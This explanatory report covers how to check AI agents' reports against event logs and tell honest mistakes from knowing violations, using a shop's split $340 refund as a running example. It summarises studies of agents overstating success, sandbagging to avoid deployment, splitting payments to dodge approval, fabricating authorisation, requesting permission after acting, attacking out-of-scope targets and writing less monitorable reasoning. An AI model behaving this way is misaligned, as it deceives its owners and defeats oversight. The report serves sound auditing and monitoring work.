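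A follow-up, *Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu and colleagues, 2026), compared confessions before and after a newer round of training. The last part of the confession is now titled "uncertainties and conflicts", which makes it close to a conflict log. After training, a model that had misbehaved was more likely to name the objective it had failed, whereas before it had often said it was unsure. Results got worse in a test of sandbagging, or deliberately performing badly. The model had learned that a score above 50% would prevent its deployment. It often confessed to giving wrong answers but didn't explain that it had done so to stay below the limit, so a reviewer would have missed the conflict that led to the wrong answers.

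Most of the missed confessions came from real confusion, where an instruction was ambiguous or the model hadn't noticed its mistake. The shop's agent might admit to splitting the $340 if it did so to avoid asking the owner, but if it honestly thought the threshold applied to each payment, it would list the approval rule and mark it as followed. Barak and colleagues add that a model may answer questions truthfully and still not reveal what nobody thought to ask. Confession training is therefore likely to reveal more knowing violations than misreadings.

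Confession training is also a proof of concept that OpenAI had tried only on a small scale, and a company that rents access to a model can't train it. An alternative, *Split Personality Training* (2026), trains a separate set of weights for honest reporting and keeps them off while the model does its main task. Training these weights therefore can't change how the model does that task, whereas confession training could in theory.

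### The arithmetic of silence

A hypothetical example shows how partial disclosure distorts a log. The shop's agents carry out 1,000 tasks, and 100 of those tasks contain a conflict. Twenty of those 100 end in a departure from what the owner wanted, and no other task does. The agents log 80% of the conflicts they handle well and 30% of those that end in a departure.

| | Logged | Silent | Total |
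|---|---|---|---|
| Conflict handled well | 64 | 16 | 80 |
| Conflict ending in a departure | 6 | 14 | 20 |
| No conflict | 0 | 900 | 900 |
| Total | 70 | 930 | 1,000 |

Of the 70 logged tasks, 6 (8.6%) ended in a departure, compared with 14 of the 930 tasks without a log entry (1.5%). If the owner has time to check only some tasks, she should probably start with the logged ones. But if she checks only those, she will miss 14 of the 20 departures. Criminologists call offences that never reach the official record the "dark figure", and *Deviant Machines* (2026) applies the term to incidents with AI agents. It notes that OpenAI's monitors covered only 20% of the samples in the training or test runs behind two reported cases.

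Checking silent tasks at random is slow. A sample of 100 would contain 1.5 departures on average, and about 20% of such samples would contain none. The owner would do much better if her software could find conflicts without the agents' help. Suppose it found all 100 conflicts. The agents had logged 70 of them, and of the other 30, 14 (47%) would be departures. Reading these 30 tasks would reveal more than twice as many departures as reading the 70 logged ones. Real software would miss some conflicts, but even with an incomplete list, the first tasks to check are those where the software found a conflict and the agent logged none.

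Changes in the log are just as easy to misread. If a new model disclosed 90% of its departures instead of 30%, the log would contain 82 entries, 18 of them departures. The departure rate among logged tasks would rise from 8.6% to 22%, although the agents departed from the owner's wishes as often as before. If a month has fewer entries, the owner may have improved her instructions, or the agents may have disclosed fewer of their departures.

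The same distortion affects comparisons between models. In *Unfinished-Bench*, gpt-oss-120b broke 89.7% of the rules in internal documents when under pressure to finish, and DeepSeek V4 Pro broke 14.4%. Of their classified violations, gpt-oss-120b disclosed 3 of 20 and DeepSeek V4 Pro disclosed 8 of 13. These samples are too small to establish disclosure rates for all document violations, but if the same shares held, a buyer relying on the models' own reports would see violation rates of about 13% for gpt-oss-120b and 9% for DeepSeek V4 Pro.

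## Checking an agent's report against its actions

An owner who relies on her agents' final messages will miss many of the rules they break. Because the agents don't write the event log, she can use it to check each statement in those messages.

### From a claim to an event

The reviewer splits the report into claims, checks each one against the log, and marks it supported, contradicted or unresolved. The evidence needed depends on the type of claim. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026), in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, distinguish claims about actions ("I edited the file"), non-actions ("I did not change the settings") and outcomes ("all tests pass"). A claim about an action needs a matching event in the log, while a claim about an outcome needs the event that verified it, such as a test run and its result. A claim about a non-action is supported when the log contains no matching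 event, and that support is weaker if the log is incomplete.

In one session, an agent reported "All tests pass" after searching the text of the test files without running any tests. In another, an agent reported that it had pushed its changes to the shared copy of the project, but the log contained no push. If the log is complete, it contradicts the claim about the push. It would also contradict a claim that the agent had run the tests, but it doesn't show whether the tests would pass.

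Evidence also has to match the claim's object, conditions and version. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that reported a fix as "deployed and healthy" based on a health check that named an older version. Another agent tested a plugin with a stand-in for its host program and told the user that the plugin should start normally, but it hung on the user's next attempt. A reviewer should separate the claim that the plugin passed the isolated test, which the log supports, from the claim that it works in the real program, which the log leaves unresolved.

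Finding the events by hand is slow when a run is long. *LEDGER* (Kim, Miao and Liu, 2026) describes software that draws a graph of a coding session, with links such as "produces", "checked by" and "supports". A reviewer can start at a claim and follow the links back to the files and commands behind it. The software extracts the underlying records mechanically, but a language model chooses the links, so the paper calls them an interpretation. A reviewer can use a "supports" link to find the relevant record, but still has to read the record and decide whether it supports the claim.

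### How much a report leaves out

Much of the evidence on agents' reports comes from one collection of real coding sessions, *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026). The sessions come from developers who installed a logging tool and published the logs with their code. By September 2026 the collection held almost 18,000 sessions from more than 700 public software projects.

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich used an earlier release with 5,851 sessions and 355,942 tool calls. They used a language model, Claude Haiku 4.5, to extract the claims from each final report, then matched each claim to at most one action in the log. Omission is the share of actions that no claim matched:

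$$\text{Omission}=1-\frac{|M|}{|L|}$$

Here *L* is the set of actions in the log, and *M* is the subset that at least one claim matched. Across the 5,115 sessions that had both a log and a report, average omission was 0.906, so the average report referred to about one in eleven logged actions.

A short summary can't have a much lower omission rate. The median session had 59 actions and the median report had four claims, so even a candid report of that length would have an omission rate of at least 1 − 4/59, or 0.93. The matching rule raises the rate further, because "I updated 39 files" counts as a reference to one action even if it accurately describes 39. Few readers would want a list of every file the agent opened, so a high omission rate isn't evidence of deceit. It also isn't a useful warning sign, because omission was only 1.6 percentage points higher in sessions where the developer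 later changed or removed the agent's code.

The researchers also gave a model only the report and asked it to list the types of action the agent had taken. They scored the list by its F1, which combines the share of listed items that are correct (precision) with the share of real items that the list includes (recall). The average was 0.202, which they interpreted to mean that a reader could recover about a fifth of the log. Length limits this score too, since a list of four correct actions for a log of 59 has an F1 of only 0.13.

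### Drift towards the plan

Many agents announce a plan before they start. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich tested whether an agent's final report resembles its plan more than it resembles what the agent did. They reduced the plan *P*, the log *L* and the report *R* to sequences of action types, such as reading, writing and executing. They compared these sequences using LCS, the length of the longest series of steps that two sequences share in the same order, ignoring any steps in between.

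$$\text{Div}(P,L)=1-\frac{\text{LCS}(P,L)}{|P|}$$

$$\text{Rep}=\frac{\text{LCS}(R,P)}{|R|}-\frac{\text{LCS}(R,L)}{|R|}$$

Divergence (Div) is 0 if the agent carried out the whole plan in order and 1 if it carried out none of it. The second measure, repair (Rep), is positive when the report fits the plan better than it fits the log.

Suppose an agent plans to read a file, edit it and run a test. It reads the file, edits it twice and stops, then reports that it edited the file and ran the test. Two of the three planned steps appear in the log, so divergence is 0.33. Both reported steps are in the plan but only one is in the log, so repair is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5.

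In the 2,327 sessions with all three records, the median repair was exactly zero and 38.7% of sessions had a positive value, so reports didn't generally lean towards the plan. But repair rose with divergence (correlation 0.55). On a scale from −1 to 1, it was about 0.77 higher when a plan was fully abandoned than when it was fully carried out.

Part of that slope follows from the formulas. If the log contains the whole plan in order, every series of steps that the report shares with the plan is also in the log, so repair can't be above zero. The more of the plan is missing from the log, the more room repair has to rise. The researchers adjusted for the lengths of the three sequences, which barely changed the slope, but that adjustment doesn't remove the formulas' effect. The paper doesn't match each plan and log with a report from an unrelated session, which would show how much of the slope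 the formulas produce.

The measure also doesn't show intent to mislead. A model may summarise from its plan because the plan is already a list. A reviewer can list the planned steps that never appear in the log and check whether the report claims they were done.

### What users notice

In *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied 20,574 sessions, 5,785 from SWE-chat and 14,789 from public exports of another logging tool. They looked for episodes in which a developer objected to something the agent had done. GPT-5.4 proposed 29,896 episodes, and a second pass by the same model rejected almost half, mostly because the conversation didn't contain enough evidence, leaving 16,118. Two experts reviewed a sample of 200 and judged 93% genuine.

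In 22.58% of these episodes, the agent misreported its own work. In one, a user asked an agent to verify that a feature was finished. The agent reported that all ten tasks were complete, but the feature failed the next time the user tried it, because the database lacked a column.

The 22.58% is a share of complaints, not of sessions or reports. It amounts to about 3,640 episodes, or 18 for every 100 sessions. The share grew between February 2025 and April 2026, while the overall rate of complaints fell. But when Tang and colleagues analysed code-editor and command-line sessions separately, the growth wasn't statistically significant in either group. Misreporting was more common on the command line, and command-line sessions made up a growing share of the total, so this shift may explain part of the trend.

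A study of complaints also can't include errors that nobody noticed. A user who trusts a false report doesn't object to it.

### Unfaithful claims in sampled reports

Yang and colleagues avoided this problem by sampling reports whether or not anyone had complained. They drew 500 SWE-chat sessions at random, took one report from each where possible, and kept 435 that described work on a task. One author labelled the claims using the conversation and tool records from before the report, and another verified the labels.

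A claim was faithful if the records supported its full scope, and unfaithful if the records contradicted it or if it clearly went beyond what they established. A missing test alone didn't make a claim unfaithful. Of the 435 reports, 162 (37.24%) had at least one unfaithful claim, and 100 of those had two or more. Some of these claims may have been true by luck, so the figure isn't a rate of false reports or of lies. The true share of reports with unfaithful claims could also be higher, because a report whose only doubtful claims were unresolved counted as having none.

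To find out what kinds of error occur, the researchers used a different set of cases. They began with 1,221 episodes of misreporting that Tang and colleagues had identified, and kept those in which a user challenged a claim and the agent then admitted that it was wrong or unsupported. This left 395 claims. They could classify 339 of them, and a claim could belong to more than one category:

| Category | Claims | Example |
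|---|---|---|
| Overstated success | 235 (69.3%) | The agent reported "Done" after 225 tests passed, but it had pushed the work to the wrong branch |
| Misreported observations | 45 (13.3%) | The agent reported 14 pending tasks when there were 10 |
| Faulty technical explanations | 42 (12.4%) | The agent presented a guess about why audio was silent as the established cause |
| Misattributed evidence | 28 (8.3%) | The agent reported that a fix was in a set of changes that had been merged an hour before the fix existed |

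Overstated success was by far the most common error, and it often accompanied real work, as with the 225 tests that did pass. However, these shares come from errors that users noticed and agents conceded. People may notice a feature that doesn't work more readily than a wrong explanation, so the shares could be different among the errors in the random sample.

The other 56 claims remained unresolved because the records didn't show the state of the work at the time. In some cases, code, images or details of the running program may have been missing. The agent had admitted fault in all 56 cases, but an admission made under challenge is also a self-report, so a reviewer needs the same evidence to confirm it as to confirm the original claim.

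### Two automated judges

Few organisations can afford to have people check every claim, so both research teams tried a language model as the judge. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich used simple rules to match claims that named a file or command, and sent the rest to a model. They then compared the model's verdicts on 99 claims with those of a human coder who couldn't see them:

| Human coder | Judge: supported | Judge: unsupported |
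|---|---|---|
| Supported | 29 | 7 |
| Unsupported | 37 | 26 |

The judge accepted 37 of the 63 claims that the human found unsupported. Their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.185, where 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect. The researchers published the failed check and drew no conclusion from the judge's verdicts, which marked 35.3% of all claims as unsupported. They describe 35.3% as a lower bound because the judge was lenient. The human found 63 of 99 sampled claims unsupported, but that rate isn't a better estimate for the whole collection, because the sample contained only claims sent to the judge and was balanced across its verdicts.

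Yang and colleagues had much better results with FaithDetector, which uses OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. It receives the report and the record of the work that preceded it, extracts the report's claims, and checks each for the four kinds of error in their classification. It must return evidence and a reason with each verdict. On 2,356 claims that the annotators could settle, it reached a macro-F1 of 93.06%. Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 for faithful claims and the F1 for unfaithful ones, so a judge can't score well by accepting every claim.

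The baseline was the same model, with access to the same records, asked only whether it could find any unfaithful claims. It reached 80.42%. Most of the difference came from claims the baseline missed.

| | Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich's judge | Yang and colleagues' baseline | FaithDetector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Material | Claim and candidate actions | Report and earlier record | Report and earlier record |
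| Claims tested | Those that simple rules couldn't match | Those that annotators could settle | Those that annotators could settle |
| Share of bad claims caught | 41% | 60% | 87% |
| Share of alarms that were correct | 79% | 79% | 91% |
| Macro-F1 | 56% | 80% | 93% |

The figures for Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich's judge are calculated from their published counts. Flags from their judge and from the baseline were correct equally often, but both missed many bad claims.

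Several differences could explain the gap between the two studies. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich don't name the model they used for this step, but they used Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025, for the other steps. Their judge also had harder claims, because the rules had already dealt with many of the easy ones. And the human had to label even borderline claims "supported" or "unsupported". In an earlier round that allowed "partial", 77% of the judgements were "partial". Yang and colleagues removed unresolved claims before scoring, so their 93% applies to claims with a clear answer. They acknowledge that their labels may share errors with the detector. Nobody has run both judges on the same claims, so it isn't known which difference matters most.

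Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, also found leniency towards confident reports when testing five models as judges of simulated customer-service work. In some failed tasks, an agent told a customer it had processed a refund when the database held none. The judges tended to treat confident closing language as evidence of completion, regardless of what the agent had done. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the best result was 0.64. The judges were GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and others of similar age or older, so a current model may do better.

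Before relying on an automated judge, an organisation should have a person label a sample of claims from its own agents' reports, including some that the judge accepted. It should also require the judge to name the event behind each "supported" verdict, and treat any that lack one as unresolved. Error rates matter even more in a search across many agents' records, because false alarms accumulate.

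### How far the findings reach

The studies of coding agents are not fully independent of one another. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich used SWE-chat, as did Yang and colleagues, and Tang and colleagues drew more than a quarter of their sessions from it. Yang and colleagues also built their classification on Tang and colleagues' episodes. If SWE-chat is unusual, the results of all three studies are affected.

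The dataset is probably unusual in some ways. Baumann and colleagues describe its contributors as early adopters who chose to publish their sessions. It contains no private company projects, and sessions that developers abandoned may have left no log. About 69% of the data comes from one product, Claude Code, and the share was 83% in the release that Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich used.

Results also depend heavily on definitions. Baumann and colleagues cite an analysis by Transluce, an AI research organisation, which found agents overselling their success in 1.8% of SWE-chat sessions. That is about a twentieth of the 37.24% that Yang and colleagues found in sampled reports. Transluce may have counted only serious cases, whereas Yang and colleagues count a report as unfaithful if it contains even one wrong number. Anyone quoting either figure should include its definition.

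Advani provides the closest evidence for a shop. Across 9,876 simulated tasks in airline, retail and telecoms service, agents falsely claimed success in 616, or 6% of all tasks and 36% of those that failed. They did so in 47% of failed retail tasks but only 3% of failed telecoms tasks, where the simulated customer could check the result independently. Advani cautions that only telecoms had such a check, so other features of those tasks may explain the difference. The measure covers only whether the agent finished the task, so it would miss a wrong explanation or a successful task that broke a rule.

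### A report that is true in every claim

Take the version of the refund case in which the payment software refuses a single payment of $340. Suppose the agent ends with this invented report: "I read the customer's letter on complaint 57 and refunded everything we owed her. I made no refund above $200. I wrote to her to confirm and closed the complaint." A reviewer with the complete log and the letter would mark it as follows:

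| Claim | Evidence | Mark |
|---|---|---|
| Read the letter | Letter opened at 13:58 | Supported |
| Refunded everything owed | Letter asks for $340; payments of $170 at 14:02 and 14:09 | Supported |
| Made no refund above $200 | No larger payment in the log | Supported |
| Wrote to the customer | Message sent at 14:11 | Supported |
| Closed the complaint | Status changed at 14:12 | Supported |

The owner would still wrongly conclude that the shop owed $200 or less, because she reads that the customer received everything and that no refund was above $200. The report never gives the amount, and a judge that tests each claim separately would have nothing to flag.

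She would get no warning from the omission rate either. The log has six events: the letter, the refusal at 14:01, two payments, the message and the closure. The claims match four of them, because the claim about the refund can match only one payment. Omission is therefore 1 − 4/6, or 0.33, far below the SWE-chat average of 0.906. The report leaves out the refusal, yet it is unusually complete by this measure.

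To catch such a report, the reviewer also has to work from the log to the report. Software can list the events that no claim mentions and keep only the kinds that matter to the owner, such as refusals, retries, overrides, payments and deletions. The list can be short. In SWE-chat, Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich found 1,148 commands that looked irreversible among the 355,942 tool calls, or about one for every five sessions. For complaint 57, the list would show the owner a refused request for $340 and a payment of $170 that the report didn't account for.

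## Telling a mistake from a deliberate departure

The owner can see the refused request for $340 and the two payments of $170, but not whether the cause was a technical error, a misreading or a deliberate choice. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a safety document for the company's flagship model, acknowledges that honest mistakes can be hard to distinguish from strategic misconduct when only the actions are visible.

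More evidence can come from what the agent had read, its recorded reasoning, reruns of the task with one condition changed, and measurements of the model's internal states.

### What the agent had read

An agent can't knowingly break a rule it has never seen. *The Agent Knew* turns this into a definition. Its researchers built pairs of tasks that differ in one fact, such as whether a note allows anyone to shut down a certain group of computers. A violation is *informed* if

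$$t_R < t_V$$

where *t*<sub>R</sub> is the step at which the agent sees the decisive fact and *t*<sub>V</sub> is its first unauthorised action. Until *t*<sub>R</sub> the two tasks are identical, so neither the agent's text nor its internal state can show whether the action is allowed.

A reviewer can apply the same test to a transcript by checking whether the rule appears before the action. In the shop, the approval rule was part of the task and the refusal arrived at 14:01. An agent could mistake "Declined" for a technical fault, but not "over $200, needs the owner's approval", so the log should keep the exact message the agent received.

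Some agents break rules mainly because they don't look them up. When researchers ran three open models as airline customer-service agents and showed them that the policy forbade an action, the agents took it anyway in only 1 of 95 cases. Two thirds of the forbidden cancellations made by one of the models, gpt-oss-20b, were for bookings it had never opened. A required check would help such an agent more than a more strongly worded instruction.

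A rule that appears early in the transcript may no longer be available to the model when it acts. A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once. In long sessions, OpenAI explains, models have used "compaction", which replaces earlier work with a summary. If the shop's agent read the approval rule on Monday and Tuesday's summary left it out, the agent no longer had the rule when it issued Wednesday's refunds, so they weren't informed decisions. The log therefore needs the text the model received at each step, including every summary.

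### Whether recorded reasoning reflects the cause

Many models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they act. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) reports that models which exploit flaws in their training, manipulate data or follow injected instructions often say so explicitly there. Such a statement, written before the action, is the most direct evidence of a knowing violation that a transcript is likely to contain.

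The value of recorded reasoning depends on whether it is *faithful*, meaning that it reflects what drove the model. Researchers can't observe this directly, so they look for signs of unfaithfulness. One approach, described in *Lie to Me* (2026), is to cut the reasoning short, paraphrase it or insert a mistake. If the answer never changes, the model probably didn't depend on the written steps. Another approach is to look for contradictions. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) treats it as a warning sign when a model gives the same answer to two logically opposite questions and constructs a different argument for each.

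By these tests, models trained to reason at length do better than older ones but still fall short. *Lie to Me* cites a comparison in which three such models were substantially more faithful than their counterparts without that training, although the comparison used only one kind of hint and one set of exam questions. *The Agent Knew* cites a 2025 paper by Chen and colleagues that found that reasoning models omit things that drive their answers. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026) found that even correct answers to school mathematics problems often came with invalid reasoning, especially when the problems were harder.

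Readable reasoning can also be unfaithful. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) scores whether a person can follow the text and whether it contains every step needed to reach the answer, and states that neither score measures faithfulness. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) points out that a plausible justification can mislead a reader even if the model made no attempt to deceive. According to research cited in *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces*, penalising a model for bad reasoning during training can make its reasoning look innocent without changing its misconduct. A company that trains its own agents should therefore not reward their reasoning for looking compliant.

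### How well a reader can predict misconduct

For an investigator, the more practical property is *monitorability*, or how well somebody reading the record can detect what the model did. A common score, defined in *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026), multiplies two rates:

$$\text{g-mean}^2=\text{TPR}\times\text{TNR}$$

TPR is the share of real cases that the reader (usually another model) flags, and TNR is the share of harmless cases it clears. The score is the product of the two, so a reader that flags 80% of real cases and clears 90% of harmless ones scores 0.72. A reader that flags everything scores 0, and one that decides by coin toss scores 0.25. The score depends on both the reader and the model under study, so a change in the score may come from either.

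Guan and colleagues, who developed the test suite that OpenAI uses, found most leading models "fairly, but not perfectly, monitorable", as *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* puts it. However, OpenAI's *Safety overview* of 3 September 2026 reported that GPT-6 Astra was less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra had more control over its reasoning and was less likely to include incriminating information in it.

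In the system card's tests, the reader was GPT-5.6 Sol, which saw only the reasoning, only the actions, or both. Astra generally scored lower than its predecessor when the reader saw the reasoning or both, but higher when it saw only the actions. Most of the drop came from short or empty reasoning, and in three of the test environments the gap largely closed when Astra wrote more.

The problem remained in two other cases, where a change that the testers made to the task shifted Astra's answers, but Astra gave what looked like an independent justification in its reasoning. In some impossible coding tasks, Astra described a workaround as ordinary code organisation, whereas GPT-5.6 Sol more often wrote that it was bypassing the constraint. OpenAI doesn't think Astra's wording was necessarily deliberate.

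OpenAI adds that Astra breaks safety and security restrictions less often than its predecessor, and that the findings on evasion come largely from tests in which OpenAI told the model to evade monitoring. But the drop in the standard tests occurred without that instruction, so it matters to a reviewer of ordinary work.

Its main effect is to make a lack of incriminating text weaker evidence of an honest mistake. Suppose honest mistakes never produce such text, and a reviewer initially thinks a knowing violation and an honest mistake are equally likely. If 90% of knowing violations produce incriminating text in the reasoning, finding none lowers the probability of a knowing violation from 50% to 9%. If only 60% do, the probability falls to 29%. These rates are invented, and OpenAI's scores can't simply be substituted for them.

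### When only a summary is stored

Customers who use Anthropic's or OpenAI's models through an API may receive only a summary of the model's reasoning, typically written by a cheaper model. *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs* (2026) compared the two and found that the full reasoning was about five times as long as the summary. One summary of a mathematical solution kept only remarks about formatting the answer.

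A summary of the refund agent's reasoning might read "worked out how to refund the customer within the payment limits". That would fit an honest misreading and a deliberate split equally well, because it leaves out the few words that distinguish them. The summary may also leave out the order of the steps, so a reviewer can't tell whether the agent considered the approval rule before or after deciding to pay twice.

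The summariser may have caused the omission, so a reviewer shouldn't treat it as concealment by the agent. The record should label the text as a summary and name the model that wrote it. Before choosing a model, an owner who expects to investigate intent should ask whether the provider keeps the full reasoning and would release it after an incident.

### Reruns with one condition changed

A reviewer can test a suspected cause of a departure by rerunning the task without it. The reviewer restores the task to a point before the departure, replaces the real tools with harmless copies, changes one condition, and runs the original and changed versions many times. If the departure is common in one version and rare in the other, the condition makes a difference. Ozer and Nti made this kind of change when they added a sentence about which instruction took priority.

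The UK's AI Security Institute ran such a comparison on Astra, according to its system card. In simulated cybersecurity exercises whose instructions didn't mention internet access, Astra attacked targets outside the exercise in 60 of 499 runs (12%). When the instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly, it did so in 2 of 500 (0.4%). Most of the attacks therefore depended on a gap in the instructions. Astra could have misunderstood the instructions or exploited the gap on purpose, since closing the gap would stop the attacks in either case.

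The evidence from Astra's reasoning is more mixed. In a subset of runs chosen as more likely to go out of scope, Astra considered the scope every time but often still violated it. It often tried to ask for permission, and sometimes went ahead after receiving only automated messages, even though in some cases it had recognised that they were automated. It also frequently considered whether the environment was simulated, and the Institute doesn't yet know how much this influenced Astra's actions.

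Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, made a different change by adding an explanation of the harm that inaccurate data would cause to the instructions for a simulated research task. Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs without the explanation and in none of 20,000 runs with it. At the original rate, about 34 of those 20,000 runs would have had falsified labels, so the difference is very unlikely to be due to chance. This suggests that the false labels weren't random slips, but it isn't conclusive, since a warning about harm could also make a model more careful. The low original rate also shows why a handful of reruns can't rule out a rare behaviour.

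*The Agent Knew* gives a clearer example of ignorance. The researchers placed open models at 99 points where other agents had broken an airline's policy. gpt-oss-20b continued with the forbidden action in 40% of these cases and Gemma 4 in 15%. When the transcript also contained a question about that action and the answer "not allowed", neither model continued in any of the cases.

Reruns can also test the reasoning itself. *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (2026) uses a score that compares how often a change affected the outcome with how often a reader detected its influence:

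$$\text{Score}=\min\left(\frac{\text{share of successful changed runs that the reader flags}}{R_{\text{effect}}},\,1\right)$$

*R*<sub>effect</sub> is the minimum share of those successes that the change must have caused. Suppose an agent succeeds in 20 of 100 runs without a hint and in 80 of 100 with one. At least 60 of the 80 successes, or 75%, depended on the hint. If a reader of the reasoning flags the hint's influence in 36 of the 80 (45%), the score is 0.45/0.75, or 0.6. The formula doesn't penalize false alarms, so a reader that flags every run gets a perfect score.

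A rerun shows what the model tends to do under certain conditions, but it doesn't establish what caused one past action. The provider may also have replaced the model since the incident. The reviewer has to let each rerun continue to the end of the task, because a change may only delay the departure. *The Agent Knew* altered Gemma 4's processing for one step to prevent a violation, but 70% of the violations prevented at that step occurred within the next six turns.

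### Measuring internal states

As a model reads and writes, each layer of its network passes long lists of numbers to the next. The researchers tested whether they could use these numbers to detect an unauthorised action before the agent took it. They used four models whose weights, the learned numbers that define a model, are publicly available: Qwen3.8-27B, Muse Glimmer 30B, Gemma 4 26B and gpt-oss-20b. The models did mock office and computing tasks in more than 200,000 runs.

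For each model the researchers fitted a linear readout:

$$f(\phi)=w^{\top}\phi+b$$

Here *φ* is the list of internal numbers, *w* holds the weight given to each, and *b* is a constant. The training data contrasted violations with permitted actions. The permitted actions included the same action from the version of the task that allowed it, so the readout couldn't succeed just by recognising risky-looking actions. After an incident, a reviewer can apply such a readout by feeding the stored transcript back through the same model, if the transcript is complete.

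The table compares the readout with a classifier trained on text and with a language model that monitored the agent's reasoning. The measure, AUROC, is the probability that a randomly chosen bad case scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. The researchers ran the reasoning monitor on only some of the cases in the first three rows.

| What was forecast, and when | Internal readout | Text classifier | Reasoning monitor |
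|---|---|---|---|
| Violation, just after the agent reads the decisive fact | 0.580 | 0.546 | 0.551 |
| Violation, just before the tool call | 0.941 | 0.934 | 0.944 |
| Same comparison, against only the permitted version of the action | 0.916 | 0.945 | 0.949 |
| False report, no pressure | 0.674 | 0.759 | 0.654 |
| False report, agent told to keep permissions out of its reasoning | 0.809 | 0.777 | 0.652 |

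Just after the agent reads the decisive fact, the readout is only slightly better than guessing. Just before the action it is very good, but so are the methods that read text, so a reviewer with a full, candid transcript would gain little accuracy from it. It clearly outperforms the reasoning monitor at forecasting false reports when the agent is under pressure to leave permissions out of its reasoning. It also takes much less computation, because it needs only a short calculation on numbers that the model has already produced.

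The readout adds little overhead, so it is practical to screen every action. In tests, the software used the readout to steer the model away from the first flagged action and sent later flagged actions for approval. The share of runs with a violation fell from 70% to 9% for Gemma 4, which still completed nearly all permitted work, but only from 78% to 60% for gpt-oss-20b.

A high score is still poor proof that a particular agent knowingly broke a rule. At its chosen threshold, the readout flagged 84% to 98% of violations and 7% to 14% of permitted actions of the same kind. Suppose 20 of 1,000 refunds are knowing violations, and the readout flags 90% of those and 10% of the rest. It would flag 18 knowing violations and 98 other refunds, so only 16% of the flagged refunds would be knowing violations.

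A low score can also mislead, because the readout measures something like the agent's belief that an action is unauthorised. The score usually stayed low when hidden instructions had tricked an agent into acting for an attacker, because the agent mistook those instructions for the user's request. A related probe, which looked for the decisive fact, detected it in only 3% of gpt-oss-20b's informed violations, although the model's reasoning mentioned permissions in 91% of them.

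The readout is also less accurate on unfamiliar rules. When one family of rules was left out of training, it averaged 0.81 on that family in comparisons with the permitted version of the action. It scored 0.64 on budgets and service limits, which is discouraging for a shop with a refund threshold. Other research cited in the paper found that some probes respond to the situation rather than the action.

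The larger obstacle is that the method needs the model's weights or internal states, and a firm that rents a closed model has neither. The researchers tried having Qwen read transcripts from closed models and using Qwen's internal states instead, but the result, 0.59, wasn't reliably better than guessing. They also used mock tools throughout and didn't test agents trained to hide their intentions from the readout.

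### Asking for permission afterwards

One finding in *The Agent Knew* can be established from an ordinary log alone. In one run, Muse shut down computers that another team had reserved and noted in its reasoning that this had violated policy. It then asked the owner for permission to shut them down, as though they were still running. The owner said no, and in its final report Muse presented the shutdown as if it hadn't happened.

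Across 1,081 informed violations by Muse, Gemma 4 and gpt-oss-20b, 70% of reports were false when the agent had asked for permission after acting, compared with 8% otherwise. Part of this gap reflects differences between models. Muse asked afterwards far more often than the other two, and about 70% of its reports were false whether or not it had asked. Within the same model and type of task, a false report was 2.8 times as likely when the agent had asked for permission after acting.

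Forgetting doesn't explain most of these reports. When the researchers inserted a correct list of the agent's actions before it wrote its report, the share of false reports after late requests fell only from 80% to 71%. Software can find late requests by comparing the time of each request with the time of the action it concerns. It should also label late approvals so that nobody mistakes them for prior permission.

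The paper also examined older transcripts of customer-service agents built on four closed models (Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini and o4-mini). These agents had made 894 changes to an airline's database. Before 60 of the 227 changes that broke the policy (26%), the agent told the customer something false that made the change look permitted. It did so before none of the 667 permitted changes. Correcting for cases the automated judge missed raises the 26% to about 40%.

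In one case, Claude told a customer on 15 May that a booking from 12 May was less than 24 hours old, then cancelled it with a full refund of $490. The paper treats such statements as fabricated authorisation, but an agent that honestly miscounted the days would make the same statement and issue the same refund. The paper found no such statements before permitted changes, but this doesn't rule out honest mistakes, because a permitted change needs no false excuse. A false justification before an action is therefore a good reason to investigate but weak evidence of intent.

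### Testing the two refunds

Suppose the owner has a complete record, including the refusal at 14:01, and can rerun the agent with a mock payment tool. Each explanation predicts different results:

| Explanation | Transcript and reasoning | Reruns | Internal readout before the second payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| The payment tool split the sum | Agent made one request that produced both payments | Two payments occur even with the limit raised to $400 | Low |
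| The agent misread the limit | "Each payment is under $200, so neither needs approval" | Splitting stops when the rule says it covers the total, but continues if the owner is merely available | Low |
| The agent followed the wording without considering the purpose | Mentions the deadline and the permitted amount, but never why the limit exists | Splitting stops when the task states the owner's reason | Low |
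| The agent knowingly avoided approval | "One payment would need approval, so split it" | Splitting continues after the rule is clarified, or stops when the owner can approve at once | High |

The first explanation should be quick to confirm or rule out from the transcript, because a tool that splits a payment leaves one request from the agent and two payments in the event log. The other explanations are harder to tell apart, because clarifying the rule would stop both an agent that had honestly misread it and one that had been exploiting the gap.

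Changing how long approval takes is more informative. An agent that splits payments to save time has less reason to do so if the owner answers within a minute, but her availability shouldn't matter to an agent that thinks no approval is needed. Suppose the agent splits the refund in 20 of 50 reruns of the original task, in none when the limit is raised to $400, and in 2 of 50 when the owner can answer at once. That would be reasonable but not conclusive evidence that the agent treated her approval as a delay to avoid, because mentioning that she is available might also remind it to ask.

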